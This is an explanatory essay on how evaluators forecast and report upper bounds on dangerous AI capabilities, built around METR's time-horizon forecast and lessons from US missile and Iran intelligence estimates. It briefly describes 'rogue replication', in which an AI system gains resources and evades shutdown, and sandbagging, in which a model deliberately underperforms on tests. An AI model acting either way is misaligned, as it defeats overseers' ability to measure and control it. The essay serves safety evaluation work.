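# Upper-bound forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities: how to estimate and report them when intent is uncertain

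## What an upper-bound forecast claims and why evaluators make one

An upper-bound forecast of an AI capability is an estimate of the level of ability that AI systems are unlikely to exceed by a stated date, under stated assumptions. It is meant for people who have to prepare for a dangerous capability before it exists. In November 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published such a forecast for OpenAI, with a "worst-case" 50% time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.

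METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it was founded in 2023, is funded mainly by philanthropic grants, and accepts free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies. METR disclosed that its independence was limited here because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, but it states that it changed no conclusion at their request.

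METR made this forecast when it evaluated a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether six more months of development could produce either of two capabilities that it treats as precursors of AI systems seizing control. The first is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the second is "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires money and computers, keeps them, and evades attempts to shut it down. METR concluded that both were very unlikely in that period, and it relied heavily on the upper bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes to reach that conclusion.

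### The parts of the claim

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when people try to get its best performance. METR's evaluation has 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR estimates how long a skilled human needs for each task, usually by paying professionals to do it. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% success is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80% success, and it is always shorter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about half an hour.

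The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people. A model with a 13-hour horizon does not work alone for 13 hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would. A model that succeeds "half the time" also does not necessarily have an even chance on each task near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of the measure that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, so people can't simply hand over every task below the horizon.

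From 2019 on, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts into growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR saw a faster pace in its more recent data, a doubling every four months, which would mean growth of eight times a year. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes in mid-November, the horizon would reach roughly four and a half hours by mid-April at the slower pace and about six and a half at the faster one. METR's figure is twice the larger of these because it is an upper bound rather than a central estimate. It allows for error in both the starting point and the pace, and for models that OpenAI might already be using internally.

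A quantile is a value that a stated share of the possible outcomes does not exceed. The median is the 50% quantile. METR picked a high quantile, the 97.5th percentile of its projections, so 2.5% of them ended higher. A forecast that gives several quantiles shows more of the spread. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile around 15 and her 80th around 40.

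METR's figure is also a one-sided bound. It limits how high the horizon is likely to be but not how low, so an actual horizon of five hours in April 2026 would have been consistent with it.

An upper bound rises when models improve, but also when the evidence gets worse. The top of METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 5 hours 50 minutes, about twice the best estimate. Three months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and too few remained to show where its ability stopped. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, suggests that the problem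 remains.

A bound becomes useful when it can be compared with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI system is judged able to cause or enable serious harm and stronger safeguards are due. Anthropic has set one for the pace of its own research, which it crosses once help from its AI lets it fit two years' worth of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own development work. METR did not express its two dangers in hours, but it judged that 20 hours, a rounder ceiling that most of its extrapolation methods stayed under, was still short of what either would require.

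### Four things that people call a worst case

METR called its figure a worst case, but it was not one in the everyday sense, because METR acknowledged that things could go further. "Worst case" has at least four uses, and a reader who confuses them will prepare for the wrong thing.

An upper bound can mean a high quantile, such as the 97.5th percentile mentioned above. That number comes with a probability, which a planner can weigh.

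"Upper bound" can mean a bound that holds only under certain assumptions, and METR's figure is also of this kind. METR assumed no "trend-break", meaning no exceptional algorithmic advance and no unusually large increase in computing power, and relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify. The 2.5% chance of exceeding the bound applies only if these assumptions hold. To use invented numbers, if there were a 10% chance of a trend-break and half of all trend-breaks would carry the horizon past the bound, the overall chance of exceeding it would be 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%, nearly three times the forecast figure. METR gave no probability for a trend-break, so nobody can do this calculation with real values.

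Trend-breaks do happen, though. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The pace changed around October 2025, a month before METR issued its forecast for OpenAI. The finding does not settle whether the assumption failed at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Still, the finding suggests that "no trend-break" is a substantial condition.

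A worst case can also be a planning scenario, which people use to find out what they would need. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal powers could be used to stop it. They select scenarios for variety and severity rather than likelihood because, they argue, even the most probable scenario rarely arrives as predicted. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. A planning scenario can be very useful without an assigned probability, provided that nobody later quotes it as a forecast.

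Some forecasts claim only a bare possibility, meaning that nobody knows of anything that would prevent the event. METR's remark that it "cannot rule out" trend-breaks is of this kind. The same words can also express a judgment with much more evidence behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that people helped by one such model, Claude Opus 4, did 2.53 times as well as people without it. The threshold was 5 times, and Anthropic was "unable to rule out" that the model called for the company's stricter level of safeguards. That judgment concerns a measured margin, so further testing could change it, whereas no test can remove a bare possibility.

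### A high bound is an early date

Planners mostly ask for a date, and METR gave a level of ability. The two are the same statement read along different axes. Let $M(t)$ be the best capability that any of the models in question has reached by date $t$, and let $T_c$ be the date on which the best capability first reaches a threshold $c$. Models have crossed the threshold by $t$ exactly when the best capability so far is at least $c$. Hence

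$$P(T_c \le t) = P(M(t) \ge c).$$

In METR's forecast, $c$ is 13 hours 25 minutes and $t$ is April 2026. The right-hand side is about 2.5%, so the left-hand side is too. On METR's assumptions, then, OpenAI had about a 1 in 40 chance of reaching that horizon by April 2026, which makes April 2026 the earliest plausible date for it at that level of probability. The 97.5th percentile of capability corresponds to the 2.5th percentile of the date. Cotra's quantiles convert in the same way. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours for the end of 2026 means a 20% chance that a 40-hour horizon arrives before 2027, and her median of 24 hours means a 50% chance of reaching that horizon by then.

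The conversion works only if $M(t)$ is the best capability reached so far, which cannot fall when a company withdraws a model. Every condition on the bound also applies to the date. METR's bound covered one developer and one family of software tasks, and a rival could reach the threshold sooner. Some thresholds may never be reached, if progress levels off first. When that is possible, an average date makes no sense, but the early end of the distribution, which planners need, is still meaningful.

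### Why not act on the best guess?

METR uses an upper bound because the dangers it studies can arise inside a company before the public sees the model. Its assessment therefore has to hold for the models the developer builds over the following months as well as for today's. A best guess below the threshold gives little reassurance about those later models, because their actual capabilities may well be higher than the guess.

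The more basic reason is that overestimating a capability and underestimating it do different amounts of harm. Suppose that preparing for a capability causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not the capability arrives, and that meeting it unprepared causes a loss of 20. If $p$ is the probability that it arrives, the expected loss is $20p$ without preparation and 1 with it. Preparing is therefore better on average once $p$ exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

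Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a threshold will be crossed within one year, 20% within two and 50% within four. Safeguards should be ready by the end of the first year, so if they take nine months to build, work should start three months from now. A planner who aims for the median date, at the end of year four, will have them ready three years late. The median would be the right trigger only if being caught unprepared were just twice as bad as having to prepare.

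METR's 97.5th percentile leaves a 1 in 40 chance that the bound is too low. By the same rule, it suits a reader for whom being unprepared is 40 times as bad as preparing. Cotra's 80th percentile leaves a 1 in 5 chance and suits a ratio of five. The rule also assumes that preparation prevents all of the harm. If the safeguards prevent only half of it, the trigger doubles to 10%.

Recent forecasts show that a central estimate can leave people unprepared for faster progress. Cotra wrote in early March 2026 that her January forecasts already felt much too conservative. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's later range for Anthropic starts where his ends. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic has probably already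 crossed its own acceleration threshold, though the company had said in August that it did not believe its models had done so. These misses don't show that the forecasters were careless, because even a well-made median is too low half the time. For the same reason, a median gives poor protection against underestimates.

Preparing for unlikely outcomes also has drawbacks. Someone who prepares whenever the probability reaches 5% will, in cases right at that threshold, prepare needlessly 19 times out of 20. Each time, the effort is wasted, and an audience that mistook the bound for a prediction will count 19 false alarms and stop listening. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

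Upper bounds taken from benchmarks may also be far above what AI can do in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this argument. It reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR had expected a gap of this kind, and treats its benchmark figures as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. Naam's evidence is therefore a reason not to read the 13-hour figure as a description of how OpenAI's agents perform at work. It is a reason to reject the figure as an upper bound only if the gap becomes so wide that the bound sets off alarms regardless of what AI can actually do.

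Each measure should have its own trigger probability. Drawing up an emergency contact list takes little effort and makes sense even at very low probabilities, which is why Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking for low-cost protection against the most severe scenarios. Halting a company's development is expensive, and the same 5% probability may not justify it.

### Whose intent is uncertain

So far the forecast concerns what AI systems could do, which intelligence analysts have long distinguished from what an actor is likely to do. Three intents may affect whether harm occurs. A human misuser has to want to cause the harm and choose to use an AI system to do it. A model acting on its own would need a propensity to do the dangerous thing when it has the chance, and METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The developer decides whether to continue, speed up or pause development,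 which affects whether the capability ever exists.

METR's bound does not depend on an estimate of what misusers want. Its only assumption about the model's intent is that the model did not hide its abilities during the tests. The bound does depend on the developer's choices, because the projection assumes that OpenAI keeps improving its models at roughly its past pace. If OpenAI paused, the true horizon would be further below the bound, while a sudden, very large investment in computing power could raise it above the bound.

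## Estimating capability apart from intent: what intelligence agencies learned

Like METR, intelligence agencies forecast capabilities separately from judging intent. They have done this for weapons programmes for decades, and the United States has released several of the forecasts, so outsiders can compare them with what happened. The most instructive come from a 1990s dispute about how soon a hostile state could reach American territory with an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 km.

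### Why analysts separate capability from intent

Missile programmes are slow and leave physical traces. Engineers have to build engines, fire them on test stands and eventually fly the whole missile, and other countries can observe much of this from a distance. In 1996 a panel led by Robert Gates, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reviewed how American agencies forecast such programmes. The panel noted in *Missile Threats* (CIA, 1996) that no country had developed a multi-stage long-range missile without flight-testing it, and that nearly every test programme had lasted several years. China spent more than 20 years on its CSS-3 intercontinental ballistic missile. An analyst who knows where a programme stands today can therefore say something useful about where it will be in five years.

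Intentions leave fewer traces than capabilities do, because only a few leaders may know them. Leaders can also change their minds overnight. In 2005 the American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they wrote that they did not know whether Iran currently intended to, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) recounts. By then they had concluded that Iran stopped its weapons work in autumn 2003, more than a year before the 2005 judgment. The National Intelligence Council (2007), which produces the agencies' joint forecasts (National Intelligence Estimates, or NIEs), wrote that a ten-year period was better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions.

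Some planners go further and use capability alone. The Jerusalem Center's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007) defends this as Israel's practice. It argues that Israel, as the most likely target of an Iranian bomb, must not underestimate the threat, so its officials concentrate on what Iran is able to do and treat Iran's intentions as something that "can only be guessed". The argument is strongest where a defence takes years to build, because a hostile government can change its plans much faster than the defender can respond. American analysts long treated Soviet nuclear forces this way too. According to the Gates panel, the forces were so large and the disputes about Soviet purposes so bitter that most policymakers accepted estimates limited to technical matters.

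The main objection to judging threats by capability alone is that many states could do dangerous things but never do. The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) judged that India, Israel and Japan could each build an ICBM in as few as five years if they had the motive, but were unlikely to make the investment. It judged North Korea unlikely to develop an operational long-range ICBM within the 15 years. A planner who considered only capability would have ranked Japan as a more urgent threat to the United States than North Korea.

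There is also a technical objection, which I find harder to answer on capability's own terms.

The level of capability that matters depends on what its owner wants to do with it. The Gates panel observed that a missile fired from Iraq needs much less accurate guidance to hit Tehran than to hit a particular military base nearby. A state that only wants to terrorise can therefore be ready years before one that wants a militarily useful weapon, even if their engineers are equally skilled. Analysts who leave out motive still have to decide what level of performance counts as dangerous, and that requires a guess about purpose.

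### A flat "will" in 1995

The agencies wrote the 1995 estimate, NIE 95-19, to support decisions on missile defence. They considered the technology, economies and motives of 18 countries. Their first key judgment was that, within 15 years, no country besides the major declared nuclear powers "will develop or otherwise acquire" a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the contiguous 48 states.

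The body of the National Intelligence Council's text is less certain, calling the likelihood that any Third World country would develop an ICBM by 2010 "low" rather than ruling it out. It also describes a faster path by which North Korea might have an operational missile as early as 2010, with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km, enough to reach part of the contiguous United States. That date required a more aggressive programme than the Council thought likely and faster progress than it thought possible. The Council gave this scenario no probability, and a reader who stopped at the key judgment would not have known about it.

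Congress's auditors at the GAO criticised this in 1996. They found that the estimate stated its main judgment with 100 percent certainty, although its own caveats and gaps in intelligence did not support that. They also found that it gave almost none of its other key judgments a level of certainty and did not identify its critical assumptions.

By then the estimate was part of a political fight. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that some in the administration had used it as a basis for deferring a missile defence system. Some members of Congress alleged that political pressure had shaped the analysis. The Gates panel found no evidence of this, and thought the technical case for the main conclusion was even stronger than the estimate showed. But it called the estimate "politically naive" and said it was foolish not to consider Alaska and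 Hawaii more fully.

The panel's criticism of how the analysts handled motive is more useful today. The analysts considered ICBMs technically out of reach for hostile states, so they paid little attention to why a state would want one. Cruise missiles launched from ships near the coast were technically feasible, but the analysts dismissed them because they saw no good motive for such an attack. The panel also complained that nobody had asked what would happen if an adversary took a route the agencies did not expect, and recommended a standing team of outsiders to look for such routes.

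### Five years from a decision

Congress then set up a commission of nine former officials and experts under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense. In the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998), published that July, the members unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could have the means to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire them, while Iraq would need ten. They added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

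The commission reached a more alarming result partly because it worked backward from the first flight of a long-range missile, asking what a country still had to do to get there. Analysts usually projected forward from the known state of a programme. The commissioners looked at inputs, such as the foreign technology and expertise a country was seeking, how urgently it was building facilities, and how much cost and delay it accepted to hide its work. They also considered which steps a less cautious builder could skip. North Korea had deployed its No Dong missile after what the commission believed was a single successful test, whereas American analysts had expected a regular series of tests.

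This method requires analysts to go beyond what the hard evidence supports. The commissioners defended it by saying that when analysts assessed important programmes only on what they knew, their assessments ran two to eight years behind the real programmes and sometimes missed them entirely. In a later letter, the Rumsfeld Commission (1999) complained that analysts had often refused to estimate anything beyond the evidence in hand, which kept them from testing other explanations of what they saw.

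"Five years from a decision" gives a calendar date only if the date of the decision is known, and the commission did not claim to know it. For Iran, it said the five years applied "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made". The missile could be ready in 2000 if Iran had decided in 1995, or in 2010 if it decided in 2005, and there would be no date if it never decided. The amount of warning would also depend on when Washington learned of the decision. If it learned three years late, it would have two years left to respond.

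But the commission weakened its own condition by writing that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were already pursuing missiles that could do it. Greg Thielmann, a former official in the State Department's intelligence bureau, argues that this gave readers the strong impression that the five-year periods had already begun. He also notes in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (2003) that the Republican majority in Congress had named six of the nine members.

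### "Could" and "likely" in 1999

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit with a Taepo Dong-1 rocket, but the third stage failed in flight. American analysts had known the Taepo Dong-1 as a two-stage, medium-range missile and did not learn of the third stage until the launch.

The next full estimate was the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). It took the commission's recommendations into account and projected both the missiles each country "could" have by 2015 and those it was "likely" to have. It based these projections largely on technical capability, and assumed that relations with the United States would not change enough to alter what these states wanted. The estimate acknowledged that this was a weak assumption over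 15 years. Iraq had shared interests with the United States in the mid-1980s, but the two had been in repeated conflict since 1990.

Some analysts objected, in a parenthetical sentence near the beginning of the estimate, that the prominence of "could" "gives more credence than is warranted to developments that may prove implausible". The passages on Iraq illustrate their concern. Most analysts believed that Iraq "could" test an ICBM with a light payload in a few years if it began development at once. The estimate called this less likely than a later and larger missile, but still included the earlier date among its key points. It also used "could" for very different conditions, assuming in one place that Iraq would start immediately and in another that Iran would have Russian help.

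The light payload limits the possible harm. If North Korea converted the Taepo Dong-1 into a weapon, about two-thirds of the payload would go to the structure that protects the warhead on re-entry. The rest would probably be too light for an early nuclear weapon, though it could carry a chemical or biological agent. Thielmann complains that this limit was not spelled out for Iran and Iraq, so a reader could mistake a warning that they could deliver a small payload for a warning that they could launch a nuclear attack.

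The 1999 estimate also dated a threat from a missile's first flight test, whereas earlier estimates had dated it from deployment. There was good reason for this, since a state that only wants to deter or intimidate may be satisfied with one or two barely tested missiles. The estimate acknowledged that the new marker brought projected threats forward by a few years. Someone who compared the 1995 and 1999 estimates without noticing the change would have attributed the whole difference to faster foreign progress.

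The table sets the 1999 judgments beside the outcomes that Thielmann recorded in the summer of 2003, five years after the commission's report.

| State | What it "could" do | What analysts thought likely | By summer 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Convert the Taepo Dong-1 into an ICBM with a light payload | Use the larger Taepo Dong-2 instead, with a first test probably in 1999 unless politics delayed it | No flight of the Taepo Dong-2, and a moratorium on long-range tests since September 1999 |
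| Iran | Test an ICBM with a light payload in the next few years, or a larger one in 2005–2009 with Russian help | Divided, from "likely before 2010" to less than an even chance by 2015 | No ICBM test; its longest-range missile in testing could fly about 1,300 km |
| Iraq | Test an ICBM with a light payload in a few years, or a larger one in 2005–2009 with foreign help | Divided, from "likely before 2015" to "unlikely before 2015" | No ICBM test before the American-led invasion |

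### Two readings of the same record

Thielmann concludes that the commission was wrong about these states' intent, how fast they could work, or both. He criticizes the commission, and then the agencies, for drawing attention to outcomes that were possible but very unlikely, when policymakers have more need to know what is probable, rather than for predicting imperfectly. He blames the resulting alarm for helping to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian missile defences, and for tens of billions of dollars of spending on a threat that did not appear.

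Defenders of the warning point to North Korea's August 1998 missile launch, whose third stage came as a complete surprise. PBS quotes Rumsfeld's testimony that the United States should assume there may be "no strategic warning" of a new capability to hit it. Spencer (1999), in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, wrote that six nations had tested long-range missiles in the previous 18 months and called the threat real and growing.

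The launch supports the commission's claim that a state may take a route nobody is watching, but it gives much less support to the five-year figure. In the 1999 estimate, the National Intelligence Council compared the launch with the agencies' 1994 predictions. Using their older methods, the agencies had expected both Taepo Dong missiles to fly years earlier than either did. They had been about right on when North Korea would show a booster with the potential for ICBM range, but had expected that booster to be the Taepo Dong-2. The rocket also carried nothing that could survive re-entry, which a weapon would need.

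The 2003 outcomes are also an imperfect test because the forecast was conditional. North Korea had chosen to suspend its long-range missile tests, and that choice is weak evidence of what its engineers could have done. Thielmann quotes a better-worded judgment that the State Department's intelligence bureau gave the Senate in February 2001. The bureau said that, among the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could potentially threaten the American homeland with them in that decade, and only if it abandoned its moratorium. Anyone who heard this knew to watch for the end of the moratorium.

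North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 and first flight-tested an ICBM in July 2017. NIE 95-19 was therefore right that no North Korean ICBM would fly within the 15 years it covered, although it claimed unwarranted certainty. If North Korea had already decided to build an ICBM by 1998, the commission's five-year estimate was too short by more than a decade. If it decided much later, the estimate may have been about right. Nobody can score the commission's forecast without knowing the date of that decision.

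### Iraq in 2002: intent in place of evidence

In the missile dispute, analysts had some evidence of capability and argued about what to add to it. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, analysts used a belief about intent in place of missing evidence. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) states without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and judges that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The same opening passage acknowledges a lack of specific information on many key aspects of these programmes.

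The analysts relied on Iraq's record of concealment to make up for missing evidence. Discoveries after the 1991 Gulf War had shown how much Iraq hid, and the analysts judged that they were again seeing only a portion of its efforts. The record was reasonable to consider, but relying on it as a rule of inference is dangerous because a lack of evidence can then be taken as a sign of successful hiding. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

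A small calculation with invented numbers shows the error. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a state has a weapon. If it does, a search will find nothing 70% of the time, because the state hides things well. If it does not, a search will find nothing 95% of the time, the rest being false alarms. After an empty search, the probability that the state has the weapon is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 75\%.$$

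An empty search lowers the probability only slightly if concealment is good. If concealment were so good that an empty search was equally likely whether or not there was anything to find, the probability would stay at 80%, but on these assumptions an empty search can never raise it.

Thielmann sees the same habit in both cases: assuming that a capability exists if nobody can disprove it. This is not entirely fair to the Rumsfeld Commission. It urged analysts to reason beyond the hard evidence and to expect deception, but in its letter it also asked the agencies to search for facts that would disprove a hypothesis. It distinguished the "highly ambiguous absence of evidence" from specific evidence that something is absent. Analysts who reason beyond the evidence without also looking for disproof have no way to find out that a worst case is wrong.

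### Iran in 2007: separate answers

The 2007 estimate on Iran came closer to what a planner needs. It explained in a text box how it distinguished likelihood from confidence in the evidence, a problem CIA analysts had worked on since Sherman Kent's time, and then gave separate judgments on intent and technical capability.

On intent, U.S. intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Tehran "halted its nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it "at a minimum is keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons" (World Politics Review, *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*). On capability, they gave an earliest date and a later period that they considered more probable. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* reported that Iran was unlikely to have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2009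 and might need until 2015.

These dates did not depend on whether the halt was real or would last. A government could still prepare for 2009 if it distrusted the judgment about intent, or plan around a later year if it accepted that judgment. Either way, it did not have to guess how much the analysts had adjusted the technical forecast to reflect a reassuring view of Iran's motives.

In a footnote, the National Intelligence Council defined the "nuclear weapons program" that Iran had halted as weapon design, weaponization and covert work on uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment at Natanz, which continued. The Los Angeles Times noted that obtaining weapons-grade material is considered the main obstacle to building a bomb, so the work that continued was the part that largely determined the dates.

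Many readers missed this. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) called the halt a "stunning bombshell" and argued that the estimate's release had set back American efforts to contain Iran. The French foreign ministry said its position had not changed, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran*, and a spokesman for Israel's prime minister questioned why Iran was investing in its nuclear programme at all. In February 2008 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that he would change how the estimate described the programme. The CIA later published a study of the episode, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, with a chapter called "The Firestorm".

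The estimate separated the two judgments properly, but it put the halt first, and the halt became the headline. Even careful readers came away with different dates. The Jerusalem Center summarised the estimate as giving Iran no weapons capability until at least 2012, while the earliest date in the Los Angeles Times was 2009.

### What carries over to AI

A forecast of an AI capability also depends on people's decisions, and it should state which ones. METR's forecast was conditional on OpenAI keeping up its past pace. That condition is easier to check than Iran's decision was, because AI developers compete openly and release their products, so METR could give a calendar date. Forecasts about people who might misuse a model are harder to make because, as in the commission's case, the decision may be made in secret.

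The upper bound and the likely value should appear next to each other, in the part that everyone reads. The 1995 estimate put the likely outcome first and left the faster path in the body. The 1999 estimate gave such prominence to what "could" happen that some of its authors' own colleagues objected. A good summary of METR's forecast would give the horizon that past trends implied beside the bound.

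Evaluators who change what they count as a dangerous capability should also report the result under the old definition. The 1999 estimate shows how a new marker can make a threat look closer. Similarly, an evaluator who switched from the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon would make GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look more than five times as capable, although the model had not changed.

One reason for trusting capability estimates is that capability changes slowly, but this applies poorly to AI. The Gates panel could reassure policymakers because missile programmes take many years and need visible flight tests. METR's time horizon for AI models, by contrast, has doubled every four to seven months. AI evaluators therefore have much less time between the first sign of a capability and its arrival.

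The other concerns observation. States hide their programmes and disguise missile tests as satellite launches, but being observed does not reduce a missile's range. When the Taepo Dong-1 flew, observers could see its third stage. Evaluators learn what an AI model can do mostly by giving it tasks, so the model produces the evidence. If it recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging, evaluators will underestimate what it can do. Intent then affects the measurement of capability, and the two can no longer be estimated separately. METR assumes that models perform honestly, an assumption missile analysts do not have to make about rockets.

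## Bounding what a model can do today

When a model passes a fair test, evaluators know that it has the ability being tested. They learn much less from a failure, because the model may lack the ability, they may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have failed on purpose. A raw test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but people preparing for danger need an upper bound.

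Part of the gap is due to chance. In its November 2025 evaluation, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. The model failed all five attempts at each project. But a model that succeeded 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%. Fifty failures would rule out rates above about 6%.

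The rest of the gap does not shrink with more attempts, because it comes from how evaluators run the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of programming flaw, and repeating that test would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry.

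Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluation has elicited a model's full capability, and further training or a new scaffold may let the model succeed at tasks it used to fail. They add that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material it reads while working.

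### How far a score can fall short

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the same logic into a formula. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect, and assume that a model always fails tests above its real level $y_t$. The evaluators report the highest level at which the model passed a test, $\hat{y}$. A function $r$ describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The probability that the reported level is no higher than $y$ is then

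$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

As an invented example, suppose the model's real level is 6 and the sensitivity is 1 at every level. The chance that evaluators report 5 or less is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Doubling the sensitivity lowers this to 14%. But if the evaluators have no tests above level 4, they cannot report more than 4, however good their easier tests are, and the error grows every time the model improves.

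### What a conditional bound can still do

The impossibility argument is sound against a bound that is meant to hold whatever anyone does with the model. It is weaker against a conditional bound, such as a claim that nobody with a given budget, set of tools and amount of extra training is likely to raise the model's performance above a certain level. Barnett and Thiergart themselves had argued in an earlier paper that evaluators should state and justify their assumptions. A conditional bound states its assumptions, but evaluators still have to justify them.

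They also accept something close to a conditional bound for human misuse. To rule out misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could find, so they need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous performance out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations achieve this. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state, whose abilities are secret. If the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour) are public or stolen, attackers can do almost everything that evaluators can.

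The condition is harder to state for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out. METR's two dangers, a tenfold acceleration of research and rogue replication, partly involve models acting this way. Bounding them also requires assuming that the model isn't much better than its evaluators at using its abilities.

### Stronger elicitation, larger budgets and safety margins

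The obvious remedy is to put more effort into eliciting the model's abilities. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, which it uses to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set, so that it doesn't tune the setup to the tasks it scores. The choice of scaffold made a large difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of less than one hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with its own, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

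The budget for each attempt also matters. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per attempt, the most it had allowed in any evaluation, but performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. This levelling off is good evidence that more tokens would add little, but it doesn't show how much an untried scaffold would add. METR also had little time to look for one. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results, so METR collected new ones and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

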